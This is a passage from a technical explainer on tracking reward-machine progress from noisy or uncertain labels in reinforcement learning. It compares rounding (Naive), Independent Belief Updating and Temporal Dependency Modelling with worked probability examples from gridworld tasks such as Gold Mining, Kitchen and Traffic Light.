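The approximation isn't the only possible cause. In their 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues ran the same method under the name "Thresholding", using an ordinary table of positions, estimated RM states and actions, but no memory of mined cells. They varied the size of the detector's errors and found that the method worked well while every cell stayed on the correct side of 0.5, but failed as soon as one cell crossed it. Rounding removes the difference between real and probable gold, and true rewards can restore it only if the learner has another way to tell them apart.

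### Reversing through a red light

In the Traffic Light task, a car must fetch a package and drive home without running a red light. It passes through the intersection once in each direction. The light stays green for a random time, turns yellow for one step, then stays red for a random time. The car can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn. The safe way to cross is to face the light and wait for green.

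The reward machine records whether the car has the package and whether it has ever run a red light, so it has four states plus a terminal state.

| Package collected? | Has run a red light? | Next important event | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | reaches the package | 1 |
| no | yes | reaches the package | 1 |
| yes | no | arrives home, episode ends | 1 |
| yes | yes | arrives home, episode ends | −1 |

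Entering the intersection on red moves the machine from a state marked "no" in the second column to one marked "yes", and gives no reward at the time.

With Naive, the trained car often reverses through the intersection on its way to the package, even when the light is red. The car cannot see the light while reversing. Because the light is red less than half of the time, the detector predicts no violation, and the estimated RM state stays in the "no" column however often the car does this.

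True rewards do count against this shortcut. If the light is red 36% of the time, as in the 2022 version, one blind crossing lowers the average final reward from 1 to $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$. But the estimated RM state doesn't reveal the mistake at the moment of crossing. PPO evaluates an action partly by whether later rewards are better or worse than predicted, and it gives less weight to differences that come long afterwards. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, an unexpected penalty 20 steps after the crossing counts for only about a fifth of its size. This delay probably helps the behaviour survive training. In the 2022 experiments, where the policy received only the current observation and the estimated RM state, Naive failed to learn the task at all.

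A better detector would not solve this problem, since 36% may be the correct probability given everything the car has observed. Li and colleagues prove that in some partially observable environments, no abstraction model can give Naive the correct belief, because that belief is a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and Naive can only assign 0 or 1.

A designer could fix both examples by moving the cut-off. Counting gold as found only above 0.7 would reject the pyrite and accept the real gold, and counting a red light as run above 0.3 would discourage blind crossings. But the designer would have to raise one cut-off and lower the other, which requires knowing in advance which errors the detector makes and which ones matter. Another option is to keep correcting the detector. Parac and colleagues note that Verginis and co-authors also round noisy labels, but improve their estimate of the labelling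 function as they go.

### Where the Naive method works

An incorrect estimate can still lead to good behaviour. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done at the start, and the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Naive assumes that none are, which is wrong in about 70% of episodes. But because of this assumption, the robot enters the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done, and it learns the correct behaviour.

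The policy can also learn to avoid situations that confuse the detector. In Colour Matching, another of Li and colleagues' environments, a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. The detector is least certain when the car is around the maximum distance that counts as touching. A car trained with Naive succeeds, and Li and colleagues think this is because it can drive closer to the pillar, which makes the detector more certain.

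Taking a detector's output as fact is safest when the agent can observe the task's propositions. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow instructions in TextWorld, whose games are played entirely through text. They wrote the instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for specifying which events must happen and in what order. The leading agents of the time largely failed to use instructions, and tracking progress through them was critical to the improvement Tuli and colleagues achieved. Their agent tracked progress with the Naive method. Although the rest of the game world was partly hidden, the agent could observe the propositions in the instructions, so it had little need to represent uncertainty about them.

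## How can an agent keep a belief about its progress from uncertain labels?

Rounding discards useful information. The Naive method treats a coffee alarm that is right 65% of the time the same as one that is right 99% of the time. Independent Belief Updating (IBU), the second method Li and colleagues examine, keeps these probabilities. At each step, the agent works out how likely each possible label is, then uses the reward machine's transitions to update the probability of each of the machine's states.

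### From a sensor reading to a probability

Two numbers describe a sensor that gives a yes or no for one proposition. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the proposition is true, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition is false. The agent needs a different number, the probability that the proposition is true given the reading. To get it from Bayes' rule, the agent also needs a prior, which is the probability $P(l)$ that proposition $l$ is true before the sensor gives any reading:

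$$P(l \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times P(l)}{\text{sensitivity} \times P(l) + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - P(l))}.$$

For the coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99, and the prior is 2/108. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the expected counts are:

| | Sensor fires | Sensor silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee present | 198 | 2 | 200 |
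| No coffee | 106 | 10,494 | 10,600 |

The sensor fires 304 times, and 198 of those firings are correct, so the probability of coffee after a firing is $198/304 \approx 0.6513$. When the sensor does not fire, the probability is $2/10{,}496 \approx 0.0002$.

When an event is rare, many of the alarms from even a good sensor are false. OfficeWorld has only one office cell, so if the office had a sensor identical to the coffee sensor, the probability that the agent was at the office when it fired would be 0.48. An agent that rounds probabilities at 0.5 would therefore believe every coffee alarm and ignore every office alarm.

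For rare events, reducing false alarms also helps much more than reducing misses. A coffee sensor with perfect sensitivity would raise the probability from 0.651 to only 0.654, but a specificity of 0.999 would raise it to 0.95.

Parac and colleagues test sensors at 100%, 90% and 80% "confidence", which is the probability that the proposition is true when the sensor fires. They set the sensitivity and specificity to give that probability. By the same arithmetic, with a prior of 2/108, a sensor at 80% confidence has a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%.

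### Where the prior comes from

Parac and colleagues set each prior to the proposition's relative frequency in the environment. In the coffee example, this is the share of cells with a coffee machine. That prior is right if the agent is equally likely to be in any cell.

A trained agent visits some places more often than others. On the short path from the start to the coffee machine and then to the office, one of the five labels contains *coffee*. With a prior of 1/5, the probability of coffee when the same sensor fires would be 0.96. An agent that still uses a prior of 2/108 would underestimate this probability. If the designer re-estimates the prior during training, the same reading later produces a different probability, and the policy has to adapt to the change. Parac and colleagues keep the sensor model fixed.

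A prior for the whole grid also doesn't account for the agent's location. The OfficeWorld agent sees which cell it is in, but Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of a proposition depends only on the reading of that proposition's sensor. The agent therefore assigns the proposition a probability of 0.65 whenever the sensor fires, even in a cell where it never fired on earlier visits.

A neural-network classifier can produce the probabilities directly, without separate figures for sensitivity, specificity and prior. But it learns how common each event is from its training data, so a change of policy can make its outputs wrong too. In the traffic-light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues first trained their classifiers on random behaviour, then kept training them on data from the current policy. They did this to rule out changed behaviour as the source of the agent's difficulties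 and to show that partial observability remains a problem even with almost unlimited data.

IBU accepts probabilities from any such source. In one test, Parac and colleagues replaced their simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on labelled data from 1,000 random episodes. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with false alarms and misses. The average F1 score was 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the decorations. With these classifiers, an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine and an IBU belief did not reach the best possible performance.

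A general-purpose model can also supply the labels. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, images of the traffic-light task and text descriptions of the propositions. It worked nearly as well for IBU as their custom classifier, without any training on the task. This is possible because IBU needs probabilities only for the propositions, so the same detector can work with every reward machine that uses them.

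### From propositions to a whole label

A reward machine reads the whole label, so the agent needs a probability for each combination of propositions. If $p_l$ is the probability of proposition $l$ at this step, Parac and colleagues give label $\sigma$ the probability

$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{l \in \sigma} p_l \prod_{l \notin \sigma} (1 - p_l).$$

With *coffee* at 0.6513 and *office* at 0.0001, the label {coffee} gets $0.6513 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.6512$, and {coffee, office} gets about 0.00007.

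This product assumes that the propositions are independent given the agent's sensor readings. The assumption causes a tiny error in OfficeWorld, because no cell contains both a coffee machine and the office. The error can be much larger in other cases. For example, if a camera gives "the light is red" and "the light is green" a probability of 0.5 each, the product gives a probability of 0.25 to a light that is both red and green. Li and colleagues' version of IBU avoids this problem if the detector can give a probability for each whole label, because the detector can then assign 0 to impossible combinations.

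### The IBU update

Let $\tilde{u}_t(u)$ be the agent's probability that the machine is in state $u$ at step $t$, and let $M(h_{t+1})[\sigma]$ be the probability that the detector gives to label $\sigma$ for the latest transition. The update is

$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u \in U \cup F}\; \sum_{\sigma \in 2^{\mathcal{P}}} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u, \sigma) = u'\big]\; M(h_{t+1})[\sigma]\; \tilde{u}_t(u),$$

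where a terminal state stays where it is on every label. For each pair of an old state and a possible label, the agent multiplies their probabilities and adds the result to the state that the machine would enter. If the detector gives one label a probability of 1 at every step, the update is the same as running the machine normally.

Li and colleagues initially assign probability 1 to $u_0$. Parac and colleagues also apply the label of the starting cell before the first action, so their example has two updates. The agent starts at (4, 6), where neither sensor fires, then steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), where the coffee sensor fires.

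| Step | Cell | $p_{\text{coffee}}$ | $p_{\text{office}}$ | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | $u_A$ | $u_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 6) | 0.6513 | 0.0001 | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 | 0 |

At step 1, the machine remains in $u_0$ only if it was there before and the alarm was false:

$$0.9998 \times (1 - 0.6513) \approx 0.3486.$$

There are two ways for it to be in $u_1$. Either it was in $u_0$ and the agent has just reached coffee, or it was already in $u_1$, and in both cases the agent must not be at the office:

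$$0.9998 \times 0.6513 \times 0.9999 + 0.0002 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.6513.$$

The remaining 0.0001 is on $u_A$, mostly because this version of the machine moves straight from $u_0$ to $u_A$ if a label contains both *coffee* and *office*. The example leaves out the decorations, so the probability of the rejecting state $u_R$ stays at 0.

### The cost of summing over labels

OfficeWorld has eight propositions and therefore $2^8 = 256$ possible labels. Applied literally, the formula needs 256 terms for each RM state, and a task with 20 propositions would need more than a million. But most propositions do not affect any given transition. The coffee machine depends only on coffee, the office and the decorations. If their probabilities are $c$, $o$ and $d$, the transitions from $u_0$ have these probabilities:

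| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| $u_0$ | $(1 - c)(1 - d)$ |
| $u_1$ | $c(1 - o)(1 - d)$ |
| $u_A$ | $c\,o\,(1 - d)$ |
| $u_R$ | $d$ |

The agent can ignore the other five propositions because, for each one, the probabilities of true and false add up to 1. If the transitions from a state mention $k$ propositions, the agent needs at most $2^k$ combinations for that state, however many other propositions the environment has. Without the independence assumption, the detector would have to supply joint probabilities for the $k$ propositions.

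The belief is also small, with one number per RM state. The coffee task therefore needs four numbers whether the agent moves on a grid of 108 cells or sees the world through a camera.

### Using the belief to choose actions

Parac and colleagues feed the belief, a probability for each RM state, into the policy along with the agent's observation of the environment. The policy is a neural network trained with PPO, which outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. With correct labels, the belief would be 1 for the current RM state and 0 for the others, so the same network design works whether labels are correct or uncertain. Their earlier version stored its value estimates in a table and had to round the beliefs to a limited set of values first.

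A network that receives the belief can learn from rewards how much certainty each decision requires. An agent that is 65% sure it has coffee might head for the office if the office is nearby, but visit another coffee machine first if a failed delivery would lose a lot of reward. The network can also lower its estimate of the return as soon as the agent takes a risk. For example, when the car reverses through the intersection, a good detector raises the probability that it has run a red light to about 0.36. With Naive, the network must wait for the penalty before it can lower its estimate.

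Parac and colleagues compared this approach with fixed cut-offs in the coffee task, using sensors at 80% confidence for all three relevant propositions. Their agents also had to learn the reward machine. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well. A cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, because none had a probability above 0.8, so the agent could not learn a machine. The belief method performed well, as the 0.7 cut-off did, and its advantage in this test was that nobody had to find a suitable cut-off in advance.

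### How IBU differs from the exact filter

The exact filter keeps a joint belief over environment states and RM states, while IBU keeps only the RM part. The probability that the exact filter gives to each RM state can be written in a form close to the IBU update:

$$\Pr(u_{t+1} = u' \mid h_{t+1}) = \sum_{u, \sigma} \mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u, \sigma) = u'\big]\; \Pr(u_t = u,\ \sigma_{t+1} = \sigma \mid h_{t+1}),$$

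where $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the true label of the latest transition. IBU replaces the joint probability at the end with the product $\tilde{u}_t(u) \times M(h_{t+1})[\sigma]$. Even with a perfectly calibrated detector, this replacement is exact only under two conditions. The newest observation must not change what the agent should believe about earlier progress, and the current label must be independent of that progress once the agent knows its history.

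Both conditions hold if every label concerns a new event. Suppose a robot pans for gold in a river, each pan has an independent 0.3 chance of containing gold, and the robot never learns the result. After two pans, IBU correctly gives a probability of $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ that the robot has found gold. Li and colleagues note that Ding and co-authors made this kind of assumption in 2011, in a method for planning robot movements from temporal-logic instructions.

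IBU is also safe when the agent reads each uncertain fact only once and the facts are unrelated, or when the machine has already passed the point where a fact matters. If the agent can see the full state of the environment, an ideal detector would identify every label with certainty, so IBU would be exact. Li and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails in partially observable environments, where in some cases no detector of label probabilities can make IBU correct.

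IBU goes wrong when several readings concern the same fact, because it treats each reading as information about a new event. Suppose the coffee sensor fires at (3, 6), the agent stays there by walking into a wall, and the sensor does not fire on the second reading. If the errors are independent, the two readings from this sensor cancel exactly, and the probability of coffee in that cell returns to its prior of 2/108, or about 0.02. But IBU treats the second reading only as evidence that the agent did not get coffee on the second step, so the belief that the agent has coffee stays at 0.65. Repeated positive estimates of the same fact can also push the belief towards certainty without any new evidence.

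Updating less often may limit this double counting. According to Li and colleagues, Hatanaka and co-authors apply the IBU update to tasks written in linear temporal logic, but only at certain time intervals.

### Earlier and related ways of tracking progress

Software engineers faced a similar problem before reward machine researchers did. In runtime verification, a monitor, often a finite-state machine, reads events from a running program and checks whether the program obeys a rule. Recording every event slows the program, so engineers may record only some, which makes the monitor's state uncertain.

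In 2011, Scott Stoller and co-authors proposed runtime verification with state estimation to handle these gaps. They model the program as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the events. Their algorithm uses this model to fill in the missing events, and tracks the probability of each pair of program state and monitor state. This is closer to the exact filter than to IBU because the belief still includes the program state, which lets evidence from one step correctly affect the probabilities of events at another.

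The algorithm needs a model of the program and must track a larger belief. With ten hidden program states and four monitor states, it tracks 40 probabilities, where IBU would track four. A learning agent's own actions also affect which events occur, so its model would need to include those actions. Otherwise, a model fitted to the agent's early behaviour would become inaccurate as its policy changed.

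Elena Umili and colleagues developed visual reward machines, which apply reward machines to environments that the agent observes through images. Li and colleagues describe the method as similar to IBU. Because this kind of soft update uses only multiplication and addition, a small change in the classifier's output produces a small, calculable change in the belief. Training can therefore pass an error in the predicted progress back through the machine to improve the classifier. Li and colleagues point out that Umili's group addressed noise in one specific setting and did not test how well such updates work in general. Parac and colleagues cite later work by Umili's group that learns the labelling function through interaction with the environment.

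Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, propose a looser form of belief. Their main method assumes full observability. It uses a finite-state machine without rewards to rank the agent's attempts at a task, then learns a reward function from those rankings. For partially observable environments, they propose a Bayes filter over environment states and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each state of the machine. The learned reward function and the policy take these as inputs. They give the standard formula for the filter but none for the confidence, which they describe as depending on evidence that the agent has completed subtasks and on the machine's structure.

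The ranking score in this variant adds three terms: the subtasks the agent has confirmed as complete, increases in its belief about the others, and the total reduction in its uncertainty about the environment. The second term counts every increase and ignores decreases. If noise moves the belief about a subtask from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3 and up to 0.6 again, the agent gets credit for a gain of 0.6 when the real gain is 0.3. A flickering detector could therefore make an attempt look better than it was. The uncertainty term doesn't have this problem because its increases and decreases cancel.

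Alinejad and colleagues sketch a proof of a proposition that the variant's policy is close to optimal if the belief tracking is accurate and the learned reward is close to the true one. The proposition includes an error term for imperfect tracking but sets no limit on its size, so it does not show that the confidence values would be accurate with a noisy detector. They leave experiments on the variant to future work.

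## Why can that belief become confident and wrong?

IBU treats each label as evidence about a new fact, which causes two errors. If the agent reads the same uncertain fact many times, IBU counts each reading as another chance that the event has happened. And if the agent later learns that the event never happened, IBU cannot lower its belief that it did.

### Digging in the same cell

In Gold Mining, the detector gives one of the pyrite cells a 0.3 probability of yielding gold. Li and colleagues use this cell to show the first error. Under IBU, the machine is still in $u^{(0)}$ only if every dig has failed, so after $k$ digs there, the belief that the robot has gold is $1 - 0.7^k$.

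| Digs in the cell | IBU's belief in $u^{(1)}$ | Correct belief, given the detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the robot neither learns nor gains anything from a second dig. Yet in the pyrite cell with a probability of 0.6, three digs raise the belief to 0.94.

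The trained robot digs repeatedly in the same places before it goes to the depot, even though it trains on true rewards and never receives one for a second dig. The value formula is probably part of the reason. It averages over RM states, weighted by the belief, so any dig that moves probability from $u^{(0)}$ to $u^{(1)}$ raises the estimated return, even if the robot already has gold. A second dig in a real gold cell moves the belief from 0.8 to 0.96. The penalty of 0.02 applies only to movement, so the only drawback of the extra dig is that later rewards are discounted by another 1%.

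In the 2022 version of the task, Li and colleagues varied the size of the detector's errors. IBU was near-optimal when the detector was perfect but did poorly overall when the detector made errors, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in one cell.

### Waiting outside the kitchen

The Kitchen environment produces the same error without any action. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer and has to make sure that the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, and the robot can't see which ones are until it enters the kitchen. It does a chore by visiting the right square. Leaving the house ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if all three chores are done. The robot loses 0.05 of reward for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it performs.

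The reward machine has nine states: one for each of the eight possible sets of finished chores, and a terminal state for having left. Each chore has a proposition that is true at every step when the chore is done, whether or not the robot can see it. From the foyer, the best possible detector therefore gives each of these propositions a probability of 1/3 at every step. IBU treats every step as a new one-in-three chance, so after $t$ steps it gives each chore a probability of $1 - (2/3)^t$ of being done.

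| Steps in the foyer | IBU: one given chore is done | IBU: all three are done | True chance that all three are done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.04 |

The true chance is 1/27 and doesn't change while the robot waits. In training, the robot often wandered outside the kitchen and never went in. Li and colleagues explain that a robot that believes the chores are done has no incentive to enter.

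Under the true rewards, a robot that enters and does the two chores that typically need doing earns about 0.85 before discounting, while leaving without entering earns about 0.04 on average. But the belief can't help the policy learn this, because it approaches certainty whether the robot cleans or waits. In the 2022 experiments, the policy received only the current observation and the belief, so its input in the foyer was almost the same after twenty idle steps as after finishing the job. IBU failed to learn the task at all, but the cruder Naive method succeeded because its error does not grow while the robot waits.

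Whether the belief grows also depends on the machine's design. IBU gives $1 - (2/3)^t$ only if the machine never removes a chore from its list of finished ones. A designer could instead write a machine that copies the list from the latest label. The two machines would behave identically with true labels, because nothing in Kitchen undoes a chore. But under IBU, the copying machine would keep the probability that each chore is finished at the correct 1/3 for as long as the robot waited. This works only because the label describes the current state of every chore, so it wouldn't work for gold, where the label at the depot doesn't include what the robot dug up earlier.

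### Persistent errors and fresh noise

The pyrite estimate is a persistent error. IBU also mishandles fresh noise, where the sensor errs independently at each reading, if the readings all concern one fixed fact.

Take the OfficeWorld coffee sensor, for which a single alarm means a 0.65 probability of coffee. Suppose it gives two alarms. The probability that the agent has found coffee depends on where the alarms came from and on how the sensor errs:

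| Source of the two alarms | Correct probability | IBU |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated cells | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same cell, with a persistent error | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| The same cell, with fresh noise | 0.995 | 0.88 |

IBU computes $1 - 0.35^2 \approx 0.88$ in every case, which is right only when each alarm is about a different cell. The second alarm adds no information if the error is persistent, but if the noise is fresh, the second alarm is strong confirmation and IBU's belief is too low.

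IBU also becomes too confident with fresh noise if the wait is longer. If the agent stands in an empty cell for 300 steps, it should expect about three false alarms and 297 silent readings. Bayes' rule would combine all of these into near-certainty that the cell has no coffee. IBU adds up the three alarms and assigns a probability of about 0.96 to the agent having coffee, so its belief gets worse with more data, while the exact belief improves.

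Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues' method for learning the machine itself, uses the same update as their earlier *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), so a second reading in the same cell never corrects the first in Prob-IRM either.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The second error appears when an agent receives evidence against something it already partly believes. In the modified Gold Mining game with the chemical test, one dig gives a probability of 0.6 that the robot has gold. If the test then comes out negative, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 0.16, but IBU leaves it at 0.6. The robot does not dig when it tests, so the new label contains no gold and the machine's state does not change.

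An episode that continues can provide the same kind of evidence. Suppose the OfficeWorld agent has a belief of 0.65 that it has coffee, then enters the office and knows it is there. IBU moves the 0.65 to the accepting state $u_A$. If the episode then continues, the coffee detection must have been false, but the 0.65 stays in $u_A$ because terminal states have no outgoing transitions.

In Kitchen, the two errors combine. A robot that waits ten steps and then enters the kitchen may see a pile of dirty dishes. Its detector now correctly gives "the dishes are done" a probability of 0, but the robot's belief that they are done stays at 0.98.

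Li and colleagues prove that no detector of label probabilities can fix this. Their example is an environment that starts in one of two equally likely states, $s^{(0)}$ or $s^{(1)}$, and never leaves it. At each step, the agent receives the uninformative observation $o$ with probability 0.5, and otherwise receives $o^{(0)}$ or $o^{(1)}$, which reveals the state. The proposition $A$ is true whenever the state is $s^{(0)}$. The reward machine moves from $u^{(0)}$ to $u^{(1)}$ when $A$ is true and never moves back.

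Suppose the agent sees $o$ before it acts, $o$ again after its first action, and $o^{(1)}$ after its second.

| | Observation | True probability of $u^{(1)}$ | IBU with the best possible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | $o$ | 0 | 0 |
| After the first action | $o$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the second action | $o^{(1)}$ | 0 | at least 0.5 |

After the first action, the agent still can't tell the states apart, so a correct method has to give $u^{(1)}$ a probability of 0.5. The observation $o^{(1)}$ then reveals that the state was $s^{(1)}$ all along, that $A$ was never true, and that the machine has never left $u^{(0)}$. For this machine, the IBU update is

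$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u^{(1)}) = \tilde{u}_t(u^{(1)}) + \Pr(A)\,\tilde{u}_t(u^{(0)}),$$

where $\Pr(A)$ is the detector's probability for $A$ at the latest step. The second term can't be negative, so the belief in $u^{(1)}$ can't fall. To bring it from 0.5 back to 0, the detector would have to give $A$ a probability of −1. Nor could the detector avoid the problem by reporting a lower probability after the first action, because IBU would then be wrong at that point.

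If the machine has a transition back to $u^{(0)}$, the belief in $u^{(1)}$ can fall, but only when a label indicates that the agent has lost progress. To learn that the progress never happened, the agent must instead revise its view of earlier labels.

### What a perfect detector could fix

This proof is part of a comparison of three methods. Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some ideal abstraction model $M^*$ would make it return the true belief $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ for every possible history. The third method, Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM), uses a model that predicts the probability of each RM state directly from the history.

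| Method | Fully observable environment | Partially observable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | consistent | not always |
| IBU | consistent | not always |
| TDM | consistent | consistent |

In a fully observable environment, an ideal model can determine every true label from the history, so Naive and IBU make the same transitions as the RM would given the true labels. An ideal model for TDM can return the true RM state with certainty.

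Naive fails in the two-state environment because it can only assign beliefs of 0 or 1, while the true belief in $u^{(1)}$ after the first action is 0.5 if the agent has seen only $o$. TDM uses its model's output unchanged as its belief. Since the true belief is a function of the history, the ideal model returns it.

Consistency is a weak property because it requires only that a suitable model exists, not that anyone can train it. TDM is consistent almost by definition. Gold Mining is fully observable, so IBU is consistent there, but the robot still digs in the same cell repeatedly because its actual detector is not ideal.

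Under this definition, the abstraction model could still prevent double counting, because its input is the whole history. It could output 0.3 for the first dig in a cell and 0 for every later dig there, and IBU would then hold the belief at 0.3. These outputs would no longer be the probabilities of the label, but the probabilities that each dig produces the robot's first gold. The other error would remain, because IBU cannot undo an advance whatever the model outputs.

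### Why Traffic Light goes well

IBU solves the Traffic Light task. The trained car faces the intersection, waits for green and drives through, as it does with TDM. After a blind crossing, IBU assigns a probability of about 0.36 to a violation, which is enough for the policy to learn that such crossings are risky.

Neither error is likely to do much damage here. If enough time passes between two crossings, the light's colour at the second depends little on its colour at the first, so two blind crossings do give a probability of about $1 - 0.64^2 = 0.59$ of at least one violation. The car also seldom gets later evidence about a crossing it has already made. It might learn something by turning round immediately to look at the light, and IBU couldn't use this to lower the belief, but a car that waits for green never needs to look back.

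The IBU agent also learns an effective policy in Colour Matching, although its belief is inaccurate when Li and colleagues test it on random behaviour. As with Naive, the car can drive closer to the pillar and so avoid situations where the belief goes wrong. In Kitchen, doing nothing makes the belief go wrong, so the agent would have to learn to enter the kitchen quickly.

### Updating once per location

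In a small grid, double counting is easy to prevent by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell. Li and colleagues call this Belief Updating+ in the 2022 experiments, where it was much more robust to detector errors than IBU. The version of TDM that they later used in Gold Mining follows the same rule. One dig in each of the two pyrite cells gives a belief of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.72$, and further digs there add nothing, so the trained robot mines several different cells before going to the depot.

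The rule requires the robot to keep a list of visited locations and recognise a location when it returns. This is difficult with a camera, because two images of the same rock are almost never identical. It is also difficult with continuous positions, because a robot that moves one millimetre is somewhere new. A designer could divide the space into blocks, but the robot will double count again if the blocks are too small and ignore gold it has really found if they are too large.

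Even a perfect list of locations would not always help, because the same error can occur in different places. A classifier that mistakes pyrite for gold will probably do so wherever it sees similar pyrite, so its readings from ten such cells are not independent. In Kitchen, the robot wanders between foyer squares and gets the same 1/3 probability for the dishes in each. It would have to update its belief only once per chore until it sees the kitchen, and a designer would need to know this in advance. Li and colleagues write more generally that an infinite state space can link the truth of a proposition across similar states in arbitrary ways.

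### An update that can lower the belief

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues address the other error with a different update. For each old RM state $u$ and each possible true label, they multiply the old belief in $u$, the prior probability of that label when the machine is in $u$, and the probability of the detector's actual output if that label were true. They add the product to the total for the RM state that the machine would enter, then rescale the totals to sum to 1. The rescaling takes probability away from states that make the detector's output unlikely.

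Suppose a machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when a drawer is open. A closed drawer has a 10% chance of opening at each step, and once open, it stays open. The detector reports "open" 90% of the time when the drawer is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. The belief is 0.5 for each state, and the detector now reports "closed".

| Old state and true label | Weight |
|---|---|
| $u_1$, drawer open | $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.050$ |
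| $u_0$, drawer has just opened | $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.005$ |
| $u_0$, drawer still closed | $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.360$ |

The first two rows lead to $u_1$, so its new probability is $0.055/0.415 \approx 0.13$. IBU could not have gone below 0.5.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the updates on simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels that came from a vision-language model. The figures are success rates averaged over five training runs:

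| Task | Naive | IBU | New update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than Naive on any of them. In two other environments, where the labels were nearly always right, the choice of update made little difference. The comparison doesn't show how much being able to lower the belief helps by itself, because the new update also uses prior knowledge about which propositions can be true together and which must come before others. For example, the drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened.

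The new update still treats detector errors in different frames as independent. But if the light makes a closed drawer look open in one frame, it will probably look open in the next. Each report of "open" multiplies the odds that the drawer is open by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, so five frames with the same mistake would turn even odds into more than 1,800 to 1. This may partly explain why closing and locking remained so far below the result with true labels. Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute that gap to the model's difficulty recognising a closed drawer and window.

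## Does predicting progress from the whole history work better?

Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) uses a model to predict the probability of each RM state from the agent's whole history, rather than updating a belief step by step. The agent uses these probabilities as its belief. When Li and colleagues compared TDM with Naive and IBU, only TDM led to good behaviour in all four of their environments. However, training the model requires the true RM states.

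### How the model learns

A designer can build such a model by training it on the outputs of an existing detector, so that it learns how the detector's errors are linked. Alternatively, the designer can train a single recurrent neural network on histories paired with true RM states. The network's memory is a list of numbers $m_t$, which changes with each new observation:

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \tilde{u}_t = g(m_t).$$

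Training adjusts both functions, and $g$ always produces probabilities that add up to 1. The latest action can also be an input. Li and colleagues mention on their conference poster that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could replace the recurrent network.

The training data record the true RM state at every step. The loss at each step is $-\ln \tilde{u}_t(u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the true state, so the loss is small when the network gives that state a high probability. Suppose many training episodes share the same history, and $u$ is the true state in a fraction $p(u)$ of them. The average loss over these episodes is

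$$-\sum_{u} p(u) \ln \tilde{u}(u),$$

which is smallest when $\tilde{u}(u) = p(u)$ for every state. The network therefore does best by outputting the correct probability, even when that probability is far from 0 and 1.

In Kitchen, for example, the dishes are done in only a third of the training episodes that begin with ten steps in the foyer. If the network output 0.98, which is IBU's belief by then, its average loss on those episodes would be about 2.6, compared with 0.64 if it output 1/3. Waiting longer in the foyer doesn't change the proportion, so it shouldn't change the output. The network doesn't need to be told that all these readings concern the same dishes, because the true RM states it is trained to predict already reflect that.

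The same training teaches the network to reverse an earlier conclusion. If the robot enters the kitchen and sees dirty dishes, the dishes are not done in the true RM state of every matching training episode, so the network learns to lower its probability that they are done to almost 0. Unlike IBU, TDM computes each belief from scratch, using a memory that can hold other facts, such as whether the robot has looked inside the kitchen.

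The correct belief given a full history doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so a network can learn it even from episodes of random behaviour. In their 2022 workshop paper, Li and colleagues prove that the network's belief is exact and the policy is optimal if both networks are large enough, training finds the best possible settings for each, and the policy gives every possible trajectory some chance of occurring. In practice, training isn't guaranteed to find the best settings, and a limited dataset will leave out many trajectories.

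### The environments and the agents

The 2024 experiments cover four environments. Gold Mining is a small test case with a handwritten belief. Traffic Light and Kitchen are grid worlds that the agent sees as images, with important facts hidden.

Colour Matching is a task with continuous movement in which a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. The car senses nearby objects by laser ranging (LiDAR) and by colour. Each episode has three pillars whose colours are drawn at random from 18, so the car has to learn which colour values go with which name.

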